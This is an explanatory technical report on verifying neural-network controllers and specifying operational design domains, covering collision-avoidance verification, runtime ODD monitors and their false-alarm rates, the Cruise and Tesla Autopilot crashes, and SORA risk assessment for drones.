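Teuber and colleagues applied the method to three systems. For adaptive cruise control, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or to list all its counterexamples. Another system steered an airship in gusty wind. Its network performed very well on average, and the team discovered only through verification that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

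The third was a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend, using networks with 270 ReLUs each. Teuber and colleagues considered only cases where the intruder flies level, the height difference is at most 8,000 feet, the pilot's own aircraft has a vertical speed of up to 100 ft/s, and a near-collision is 6 to 40 seconds away. The result depends on the previous advisory, because a different network handles each one.

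| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
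| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network reverses its earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. A developer could in principle exclude such situations from the ODD, but a specification with 49,428 exclusions would be too long to read. Teuber and colleagues suggest using the regions to retrain the network or to design a fallback controller.

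The two "safe" results depend on the restriction to level flight. When the intruder could climb or descend, the team found counterexamples for both networks. Since the pilot can't make the intruder fly level, this restriction is an assumption about someone else's behaviour, like the limit on the front car's braking in RSS. The results also exclude cases where the network advises "clear of conflict". The tool builds on the verifier nnenum, whose 2026 version gave 58 wrong answers or missing counterexamples in the competition. This doesn't show that the 2024 results are wrong, but it is a good reason to repeat them with another verifier.

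A *Lyapunov function* can also remove the time limit. It assigns each state a number, much like an energy, that keeps falling as the controller brings the vehicle back to a steady position. The competition includes 80 queries of this kind about a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions, and α,β-CROWN settled them all, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These queries model the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so a proof covers the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

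### Why "pedestrian present" is not a region of pixels

In all these closed-loop proofs, the network receives exact physical quantities. A camera-based controller instead receives pixels, while its ODD specification uses concepts such as "pedestrian" and "hard shoulder", a mismatch called the *semantic gap*.

Suppose, for example, that a camera has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and that a pedestrian appears as one black pixel on a white road. The image is (0, 255) if the pedestrian is on the left and (255, 0) if they are on the right. The smallest pair of brightness ranges that includes both images is 0 to 255 for each pixel, but those ranges also include (255, 255), an empty road. A car proved to brake for every image in these ranges would therefore also brake when nobody is there.

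The mismatch gets worse as the number of pixels grows. The set of images that show a pedestrian has a complicated shape in the space of all images. Nobody can describe that shape as limits on individual pixels, and a formula that did so would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

Verifiers therefore usually start from a recorded image and allow small changes. One set of queries in the competition tests whether a simplified version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, still detects the same object when the pixels change slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases. In another set, the best tools proved 93 of 100 queries about small movements of an indoor robot's camera, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. But a camera on a moving car shifts much further than that between two frames.

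To verify a controller that takes images as input, engineers can add a second network that generates the images from a few physical quantities and some extra numbers that represent variation in the scene. They connect its output to the controller's input and verify the two networks as one. The competition includes a combined network of this kind for aircraft taxiing. Its four inputs are the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

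These queries tested whether the output stays close to that of a simpler linear model, which is only a step towards a safety proof. The proofs also cover only the images that the generator can produce, and two numbers can't represent every shadow, puddle and worn marking on a taxiway.

### TaxiNet and the probability of misreading an image

A less demanding approach is to measure how often the network is wrong. Boeing developed TaxiNet, a neural network for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error, and a conventional program uses these estimates to steer.

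In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network, TaxiNet, with tables of error rates. They divided the distance and the heading error into ranges, ran 11,108 test images through TaxiNet, and counted how often it estimated each possible range for each true range. This doesn't require access to the network's internal numbers, so its size doesn't matter. The tables, combined with a model of the aircraft and the steering program, give the probability of moving from any state to any other. A program can then use these probabilities to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

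Such a probability depends strongly on whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft near the edge leaves the taxiway if the network misreads three images in a row. If it misreads 3% of images and the errors are independent, the probability is 0.03³, or 27 in a million. Now suppose that the 3% is an average of 1% in bright light and 5% in dim light, and that each occurs half the time. If errors are independent within each condition, the probability is 1 in a million in bright light and 125 in a million in dim light, for an average of 63 in a million. If a patch of glare spoils all three images, the probability could be as high as 3%.

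*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) accounts for lighting by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and building a separate error table for each. It analyses 20 steps of taxiing in each kind of light, as well as changes between the two. For comparison, it includes a model that picks the lighting at random at every step, as a single table implicitly does. The paper also applies the method to a simulated F1Tenth race car. Separate tables help only with causes of error that the developers have identified and can label in their images.

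Engineers can also run the analysis backwards to find what perception must achieve. In the invented example, the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as the network never misreads three images in a row near the edge. This condition is an assumption in the contract sense, and it is much weaker than requiring every estimate to be right. It also gives the network's developers a specific requirement to test against.

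The error rates themselves are uncertain, particularly for rare situations. If 100 independent images show the aircraft near the edge and the network reads all of them correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The test images also have to resemble those the camera will capture in service. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from the model, and validates the guarantee for the setting where the system is deployed.

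That last step matters because an ODD specification defines which conditions are allowed, but not how often each occurs. Two airports may both satisfy "daylight, dry, marked centre line" even if one has fresh paint and the other has faded paint under low sun. TaxiNet's error rate could differ between them, and a probability calculated for the first would not apply to the second.

### How large a system, and on what assumption?

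| System | Size | What the analysis covers | What it assumes about perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | One decision, over ranges of distance, angle and speed | The inputs are exact |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 270 ReLUs | Unlimited time, with an intruder in level flight | The inputs are exact |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Small changes to one photograph | Nothing about other photographs |
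| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 parameters, 4 inputs | One decision | The generator can produce every relevant image |
| TaxiNet with error tables | Any size | A probability over a number of steps | Error rates in the test images also hold in service |

The largest network in the table has the narrowest guarantee. Teuber and colleagues explain their limit of 270 ReLUs by a similar tradeoff. They say their tool covers the whole input space, while tools that handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs check only tiny fractions of it.

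*End-to-end* driving policies, which turn camera images directly into steering and braking, are harder still to verify. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a full policy of this kind. TaxiNet's error tables work because the network outputs an estimate that engineers can compare with the aircraft's true position. An end-to-end policy may output no such estimate, and there is often no single correct steering angle. Engineers could instead tabulate which actions the policy chooses in each state, but on a busy road the state includes every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, so the table would soon become too large to fill.

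A developer can avoid part of this difficulty by splitting the system into a detector and a small braking controller. For the motorway car, a verifier could then prove that the controller brakes hard enough for every gap, speed and level of friction in the ODD. The evidence for the detector would still be an error rate measured on recorded images.

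## Can the system tell when it is leaving its domain?

A system can tell that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD) only if its sensors and software measure the condition that has changed, and even the best monitors miss some exits and raise many false alarms. Proofs and measured error rates hold only under stated conditions, so the system needs onboard ODD monitoring, which checks during operation whether current conditions satisfy the ODD specification.

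### Three questions about one image

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors by the question they answer:

- An *ODD monitor* checks whether the listed operating conditions hold.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* examines the network's internal values or its output for signs that the output is wrong.

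Their example is a network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. Its ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and a position within a cone that extends 3 nautical miles from the runway. At 4 nautical miles on a clear day, the aircraft is outside the ODD, but the image may look much like the training images and the network may still find the runway. At 2 nautical miles with a noisy camera, the listed conditions hold, but the image looks unlike the training images. The network can also misplace the runway in a clear, ordinary image taken inside the cone.

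Dario and colleagues built a simple monitor of each kind. The ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejected extreme values. The third monitor recorded the values in the network's last layer during correct detections and rejected outputs whose values fell outside those ranges. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the network alone made an error in 20% of cases. The published results give these rates:

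| Monitor | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 77% | 20% | 21% |
| Out-of-distribution | 80% | 19% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 80% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 41% |

The first two monitors did barely better than chance. The ODD monitor rejected 21% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, while rejecting 21% at random would catch about 21%. The out-of-model-scope monitor was more useful, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting only 11% of the images. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other because their gains nearly add up, but the gains from random rejections would largely add up too. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

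The network erred on 22% of images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so leaving the ODD made little difference to its accuracy. An ODD monitor is still worth having because it keeps the aircraft within the conditions for which the developers have evidence, but it doesn't predict whether a particular output is right. Guérin and colleagues made a similar point about unfamiliar inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), arguing that developers should judge monitors by how many incorrect predictions they catch.

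In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images. With the mildest electronic noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the network had read correctly. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor missed 85% of the errors. They also added fog, which the ODD excludes. The ODD monitor would still have accepted a foggy image taken from the right position, because the dataset has no weather records to check.

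### What measurement error does to the formal definition

Shakeri states ODD monitoring as an equivalence in which the current conditions belong to the ODD exactly when they satisfy the specification. But Shakeri defines the current conditions as the values the vehicle's sensors measure. The equivalence always holds for those values, and it holds for the actual road only if the measurements are right. Shakeri leaves methods for handling measurement error to later work.

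The motorway car's ODD includes the condition μ ≥ 0.28, the friction it needed to stop within 60 metres. If the car's estimate of friction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, then when the actual friction is 0.27, the car is outside its ODD but about 42% of its estimates will be 0.28 or more. The developers can add a safety margin by requiring an estimate of at least 0.38, which reduces this to 1.4%. But the monitor will then also reject about a third of the estimates on a road with a friction of 0.40, where the car could stop comfortably.

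A margin can't protect against errors in a yes-or-no attribute. If the detector misses the person on the hard shoulder, "pedestrian present" is wrongly set to false and Shakeri's formula evaluates to true. The braking controller probably relies on the same detector, so the same error would make both the controller and the monitor fail. A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, helps only to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first.

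A monitor can also return "unknown". It returns "inside" if every value consistent with the sensor readings satisfies the specification, "outside" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. This applies the open-world assumption to sensor readings. On a wet night, the monitor may return "unknown" most of the time.

### Why most alarms can be false

Exits are rare for a vehicle that mostly stays where its makers intended, and this makes even an accurate monitor troublesome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor makes one check a minute and that the car is outside its ODD in one check out of 1,000. The monitor misses 5% of exits and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks inside the ODD. In 100,000 checks:

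| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the ODD | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 9%, are genuine. The driver or passengers would get a false alarm about every hour and forty minutes. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors in successive checks are independent, the false-alarm rate for a pair of checks falls to 0.01%, while the miss rate rises from 5% to almost 10%. But successive errors tend to occur together, as in the taxiing example, and waiting uses up time that the car may need to stop.

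The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed exits from the domain depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only makes the car slow down slightly, a false alarm every hour or two may be tolerable. If it makes the car stop in traffic, the alarms could cause more danger than the exits they detect.

### Learning the boundary from simulation

These monitors require a specification written in terms the car can measure, which is often difficult to produce. A simulator has the exact position of every vehicle, for example, but a real car has only estimates. Torfah and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed using simulation to learn a monitor that uses only quantities the car can observe. Their method treats the driving system as a black box, so it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

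Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, restates their definitions and applies a variation of the method. In outline, it works like this:

1. Describe a driving scenario in Scenic, a language that generates many random versions of it.
2. Run the simulations, and label each short history of observations according to whether the car breaks its safety specification a set number of steps later.
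3. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the history.
4. Search for counterexamples, which are histories where the classifier misses a violation or raises a false alarm.
5. Add them to the training data and repeat.

The result is a *predictive* monitor, which raises the alarm before the violation. It also defines the ODD differently. SAE's ODD is what the manufacturer intends, whereas here it is the set of observation histories after which the system stays safe for another d steps. Taken literally, the definition in Cluitmans's thesis requires safety under every possible continuation, including ones in which the car does something its controller would never command, so almost no history would qualify. Presumably the intended condition is that every continuation the system can actually produce is safe.

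Torfah and colleagues evaluated their framework on a driving case study. In Cluitmans's own test, a car had to avoid a parked one in three scenarios of increasing complexity, and it braked in response to alarms. In the simple scenarios, the decision trees resulted in very few collisions and a stable rate of alarms. As the scenarios grew more complex, the trees fitted their training data too closely and raised far more alarms than there were violations. Cluitmans also counts a collision after an alarm as a violation, because a correct prediction is useless if the car can't brake in time.

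Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) also found earlier learned monitors too sensitive to their training data and hard to interpret. They instead learn formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities change over time. Each formula gives a yes or no and a margin, such as "inside by 0.4 metres", and the monitor combines the margins from several formulas. They report better results than existing methods in two driving case studies.

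A learned boundary is also limited by the simulator's accuracy. If simulated rain darkens the image but doesn't reduce the road's grip, the monitor will learn nothing about skidding.

### Combining hazards, conditions and uncertainty

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, at the German research institute fortiss, start from what could go wrong. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian hidden behind another object.

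They trace this hazard through a *fault tree*, a diagram of the events that could together cause it, such as a failure to detect the pedestrian. They link each event to measurable conditions, including fog, lighting and speed. They then convert the tree into a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by conditional probabilities. Further variables describe how well the training data and tests cover the relevant scenarios, and how uncertain the detector is. They estimate that uncertainty by running the detector several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. When the car detects rain, the program enters "rain" as evidence and recalculates the confidence that the detector is working safely.

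This design is attractive because it combines the three earlier questions into one number that an engineer can trace back to a hazard. However, the evidence for it is thin. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated it in a driving simulator with changing weather, and they report no miss or false-alarm rates. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities. The data coverage measure divides the number of relevant samples by the total, so a dataset that showed one relevant scenario 10,000 times would get a perfect score.

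They also used a decision tree to refine the ODD's limits from simulation runs, but two of the published rules contradict each other. For the same range of lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain. Both rules apply to a car driving at 60 km/h in little rain. Perhaps the first rule was meant to apply only up to 56.64 km/h, but then the car would be outside its ODD at 50 km/h and re-enter it by accelerating to 60. An engineer should read such rules before any car uses them, and a solver could have found this contradiction automatically.

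### Adapting when a component fails

The ODD depends on the vehicle's equipment, and equipment can fail during a journey. Colwell and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping an on-board version of the ODD that the software can restrict when a component degrades. The vehicle can continue if current conditions are inside the restricted domain. Otherwise it has to respond in a way that suits its remaining abilities.

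In the braking example, a sensor fault that cuts the detection range from 60 to 50 metres raises the friction the car needs from 0.28 to 0.34. The fault therefore puts a road with a friction of 0.30 outside the ODD, although the road hasn't changed. The car could limit its speed and carry on, which is often better than stopping at once.

This approach relies on the car detecting the fault, but a dirty lens may degrade the image without producing an error message. It also needs safety evidence for each restricted domain. Ten components can fail in 1,023 different combinations, so developers would have to group these into a few degraded modes, each with limits cautious enough for every combination in the group.

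A system can also carry several controllers. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car with several lane-keeping networks, one of which may be better in rain and another at night. A monitor selects the network with the lowest estimated probability of breaking the safety specification in the current context. It does not average their outputs, because a bad network could then spoil a good one's steering. If none of the networks can be trusted, the monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller.

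The monitor learns these probabilities by trying controllers in different simulated contexts and recording violations. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on how far its choices can fall short of those of the best monitor of the same type. In two simulated driving scenarios, they also report clear improvements in safety and performance over methods that ignore context. The bound assumes that a weighted sum of the context variables determines the probability of a violation. With brightness as the only variable, the estimated risk can rise or fall with brightness, but it can't be high in both darkness and glare and low in between, as it would be for many cameras. Engineers who notice this problem could add the square of brightness as a variable.

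### Handing over and stopping

When a monitor detects an exit, a Level 3 system signals the driver to take over, which regulators call a *transition demand*. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in 10 seconds.

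Ten seconds is enough when the car can predict that it will leave the ODD, such as at the end of a motorway on its map, but far too long when there is a patch of ice 80 metres ahead. The automated system has to handle the ice on its own, so the developer needs evidence of how the system behaves just outside the ODD as well as inside it.

Stopping is not always safe either. Suppose the car stops in its lane beyond a bend, where following drivers can't see it until they are 80 metres away. A lorry at 90 km/h whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop, so it would hit the car. A stopped car can also block an ambulance or come to rest on a railway crossing. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the car must keep driving with a system that may already be failing. The safest response depends on the surroundings, which the car may be misperceiving.

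### The Cruise collision

A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can injure someone, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and published both in January 2024. According to Exponent, the software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded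 that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The car was within its ODD as usually specified. Cruise had had permission since August 2023 to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour, and a monitor that checked the road, the weather and the time of day would have found nothing wrong. The failure concerned the second and third questions, because a person under the car was presumably an unfamiliar input and the software misinterpreted the collision.

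California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash, so that the car would stay still in similar cases. But staying still after every collision would have its own risks, for instance after a light scrape in a fast lane. The software has to identify what happened before it can choose whether to stay still or move.

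### Autopilot outside its intended conditions

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has examined the problem of systems that keep working where their makers did not intend them to. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering function for highways without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere.

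In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In its 2017 report, the NTSB found that drivers could continue to misuse such systems unless the systems restricted themselves to suitable conditions. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to limit use to those conditions, and find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying the safeguards.

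In March 2019 another driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way. He had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before his car hit a crossing lorry. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could operate and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method. Tesla had told investigators that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. SAE J3016 gives Level 2 features a limited ODD but doesn't require the car to enforce it.

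Road type changes slowly, and a car can look it up on a map, so detection was not the obstacle here. General Motors' Super Cruise already worked only on roads that the company had mapped. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company still hadn't formally responded to the 2017 recommendations.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after a NHTSA investigation. The software update added warnings and checks on the driver's attention, including extra checks away from controlled-access highways, but did not confine Autopilot to those highways. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the update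 were still crashing. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, in which a car on Autopilot ran through a T-junction.

In October 2024 NHTSA also began investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly. Visibility is much harder to monitor than the type of road, because the car has to recognise glare with the same cameras that the glare impairs.

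## How are operating domains specified for drones and other aircraft?

Regulators mainly specify where a drone may fly and how many people could be underneath it. They specify much less about the conditions its controller can handle, so the developer of a learned component has to describe those separately.

A road confines a car to a known surface, but a drone's operating domain has to limit height as well as horizontal position. Wind carries the drone sideways and can change with altitude. Most drones find their position from satellites, so losing the signal disables both navigation and the check that the drone is inside its permitted volume. If the radio link also fails, the remote pilot can't take over.

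Stopping is also harder for aircraft. A multicopter can hover only while it has battery power and a usable position estimate, and most fixed-wing aircraft can't hover at all. Switching off the motors ends the flight but drops the aircraft on whatever is below, so before take-off the operator has to consider whether the ground under the route makes this fallback acceptable.

### The volumes in SORA

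Many authorities assess drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. It covers flights that are riskier than ordinary hobby flying but don't need the full certification process of crewed aircraft. Version 2.5, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), defines these spaces:

- The *flight geography* is where the drone flies in normal operation.
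- The *contingency volume* surrounds the flight geography. A drone that enters it must carry out a procedure to return.
- The *operational volume* is the flight geography and the contingency volume together.
- The *ground risk buffer* is a strip of ground around the operational volume, where a drone that has left the volume should come down.

Leaving the operational volume counts as a loss of control, as does any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The crew must then try to regain control or limit the harm, for instance by ending the flight immediately.

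The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, requires applicants to submit the flight and contingency volumes as map coordinates with heights. A computer can therefore use geometry to check whether a drone is inside these volumes, without interpreting a phrase like "on the road", although the check is only as accurate as the drone's position estimate.

The EU's aviation safety agency adopted SORA 2.5 as guidance in September 2025 and kept version 2.0 in force (EASA, 2025). Norway's Civil Aviation Authority planned to stop accepting new applications under version 2.0 after March 2026 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025).

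### One flight with numbers

Suppose a multicopter measuring 0.9 metres across is photographing crops beyond its pilot's sight. It flies at 10 m/s and has a top speed of 20 m/s. Its flight geography is 400 metres long, 100 metres wide and 60 metres high.

The contingency volume has to be wide enough for the drone to stop after it crosses the edge of the flight geography. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, adds up the position and map errors, the distance flown before the drone reacts and the distance it needs to stop:

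d = errors + vt + v²/(2g tan φ)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and φ is the angle to which the drone tilts to brake. Apart from the errors, the formula is the same as the stopping distance in the motorway example, with tan φ in place of friction. With 7 metres of errors, a reaction time of 1 second and a tilt of 30°, d is about 26 metres.

That result is right only if v is ground speed. If the controller limits airspeed to 10 m/s and a tailwind adds 8 m/s, the drone moves over the ground at 18 m/s and needs about 54 metres, ignoring drag. It would overshoot the contingency volume even with every component working correctly. The operator could set a limit on wind or ground speed, or widen the volume.

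Under SORA's simplest rule, the ground risk buffer is as wide as the operational volume is high. If the contingency volume extends 20 metres above the flight geography, its top is at 80 metres and the buffer is 80 metres wide. The whole footprint measures 612 by 312 metres, or 0.19 km², nearly five times the area of the flight geography.

This buffer is wide enough for a simple fall. From 80 metres, the drone reaches the ground in about 4 seconds and travels at most 73 metres horizontally at 18 m/s. But if it descends under a parachute at 5 m/s, it stays in the air for 16 seconds, and the same 8 m/s wind carries it 128 metres. A parachute softens the impact but enlarges the area where people might be hit, so JARUS requires operators who use one to recalculate the buffer.

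The operator next finds the *ground risk class*, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the footprint. For a drone no larger than 1 metre and no faster than 25 m/s, the class is 1 over ground that the operator keeps clear of uninvolved people and 2 where fewer than 5 people live per square kilometre. It rises by one for each tenfold increase in density after that.

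The *air risk class* reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft, from ARC-a (almost never) to ARC-d (often). Uncontrolled rural airspace below 500 feet is normally ARC-b. The ground and air risk classes together determine the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), which runs from I to VI. A higher SAIL requires stronger evidence that the operation will stay under control. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* assumes that a SAIL II operation loses control less than once in 100 flight hours, and that each higher level divides the rate by ten.

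Now suppose the edge of a village with 800 people per square kilometre lies inside the buffer. The operational volume is still over farmland, so the air risk class doesn't change, but the ground risk class does:

| | Farmland only | Village edge in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density | 10 people/km² | 800 people/km² |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class | ARC-b | ARC-b |
| SAIL | II | IV |
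| Assumed limit on losses of control | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Deaths per million flight hours at that limit | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The last row uses an invented figure of 8 m² for the area in which a crash would kill someone. It also assumes that everyone is outdoors and that every loss of control ends in a crash in the most populated part of the footprint. Both results meet SORA's target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. At the farmland rate of one loss of control in 100 hours, the village flight would cause 64 deaths per million flight hours.

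SORA also lets operators lower the ground risk class with mitigations, such as showing that most people would be indoors and that the drone can't penetrate a roof. In this example, moving the flight far enough away to keep the village out of the buffer would be easier.

JARUS also considers where a drone might crash if it flew away beyond the buffer. For this drone, that area extends 5 kilometres from the operational volume. If an open-air concert with 50,000 people were within 1 kilometre, the measures that contain the drone would need medium rather than low robustness, so the operator has to check for such events before flying.

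### Exposure to harm and what the controller can handle

The number of people in the village has no effect on how well the drone flies. Its controller receives the same sensor readings and has to cope with the same gusts whether the buffer contains wheat or houses. Population density and air traffic limit exposure to harm, while other conditions describe what the controller can handle:

| Condition | Does it limit exposure to harm? | Does it describe what the controller can handle? |
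|---|---|---|
| At most 50 people/km² below | Yes | No |
| Uncontrolled rural airspace | Yes | No |
| Wind up to 8 m/s | Indirectly, through the size of the volumes | Yes |
| Position error up to 3 m | Indirectly, through the size of the volumes | Yes |
| Daylight | Very little | Yes, if the controller uses a camera |

SORA covers the conditions the controller operates in mainly through two of its 17 safety objectives. The first is that the operator defines measurable environmental conditions for safe flight and stays within them. The second is that the designer makes the drone suitable for adverse conditions.

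For the farmland flight, the operator may declare that it meets the first objective, and nobody has to demonstrate the second to the authority. With the village in the buffer, the first objective requires supporting evidence, and the second requires high robustness, which normally involves a check by a competent third party. The drone and the weather are the same in both cases, but the authority accepts less evidence about the controller over farmland because a failure there would probably hurt nobody.

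A SORA approval is therefore weak evidence about a learned controller's ODD. A network that lost control once every 200 hours could satisfy the rate assumed for SAIL II. If the operator later wants to fly the same drone over a town, the approval and a record of uneventful flights over fields don't show that the controller is good enough.

The drone's sensors must also detect crewed aircraft early enough for the drone to avoid them. In ARC-b airspace below 500 feet, JARUS expects a drone to do this mostly by descending rapidly. If the crop drone needs 5 seconds to detect a helicopter and respond, and another 8 seconds to descend from 60 to 20 metres, a helicopter at 60 m/s covers 780 metres in those 13 seconds, so the drone has to detect it from at least that far away.

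SORA does not yet address collisions between drones. Bjørner's 2017 domain model of drone swarms describes a geography, an enterprise's drones, other parties' drones, and a command centre that monitors and directs the enterprise's swarms. Only the command centre has a record of which drones make up a swarm, so two drones flying side by side may be unconnected. The model leaves out air traffic management, however, so it has no rules for which drone gives way.

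### EASA's two domains

The crop drone might use a neural network to find a place to land in an emergency. SORA's volumes and wind limits don't specify which images the network must handle.

EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates these two levels by assigning an *operational domain* (OD) to the whole system and an *operational design domain* (ODD) to an "AI/ML constituent". An AI/ML constituent is a learned model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. EASA's OD is therefore close to SAE's ODD and differs from Shakeri's operational domain, which contains every condition a vehicle could meet.

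For the crop drone, the system's OD might be daylight, a height of up to 60 metres and wind of up to 8 m/s. The landing network receives images rather than the wind speed, and wind changes those images by tilting the drone. If the drone leans 10° to hold its position at a height of 60 metres, a camera fixed to its body points at a spot almost 11 metres from the point directly below the drone. The network's ODD therefore needs to specify a range of camera angles, and the developer has to work out which angles can occur within the wind limit.

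Speed and height must similarly be translated into their effects on the image. At 10 m/s, an exposure of a hundredth of a second blurs the image by the equivalent of 10 centimetres on the ground, about a fifth of the width of a person seen from above. A person covers about one-sixteenth as many pixels from 60 metres as from 15. Rabe includes altitude in the description of a drone's own motion because it directly affects what the camera captures.

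The system can be inside its operating domain while the network is outside the domain specified for it. For example, a low sun may overexpose the camera during permitted daylight hours, or a gust may tilt the drone further than in any training image. An onboard monitor that checks only the system's conditions would detect neither problem.

EASA uses the two domains to set requirements for the data in both training and operation. The developer must show that the data are correct, complete and representative, and that the network performs well enough on unseen data and remains robust in all foreseeable conditions. For example, a thousand correctly labelled photographs taken at noon in July would be a poor basis for the landing network because they would not represent other times of day or year.

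EASA acknowledges that some of these aims are beyond current technology, so it will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, the two aviation grades where an error could have the worst consequences. The paper covers systems that assist people or act under their full oversight. It defers systems with full authority to decide and act, even if a person monitors them remotely. A drone that chose its own landing site and landed there on its own authority would probably be one of these.

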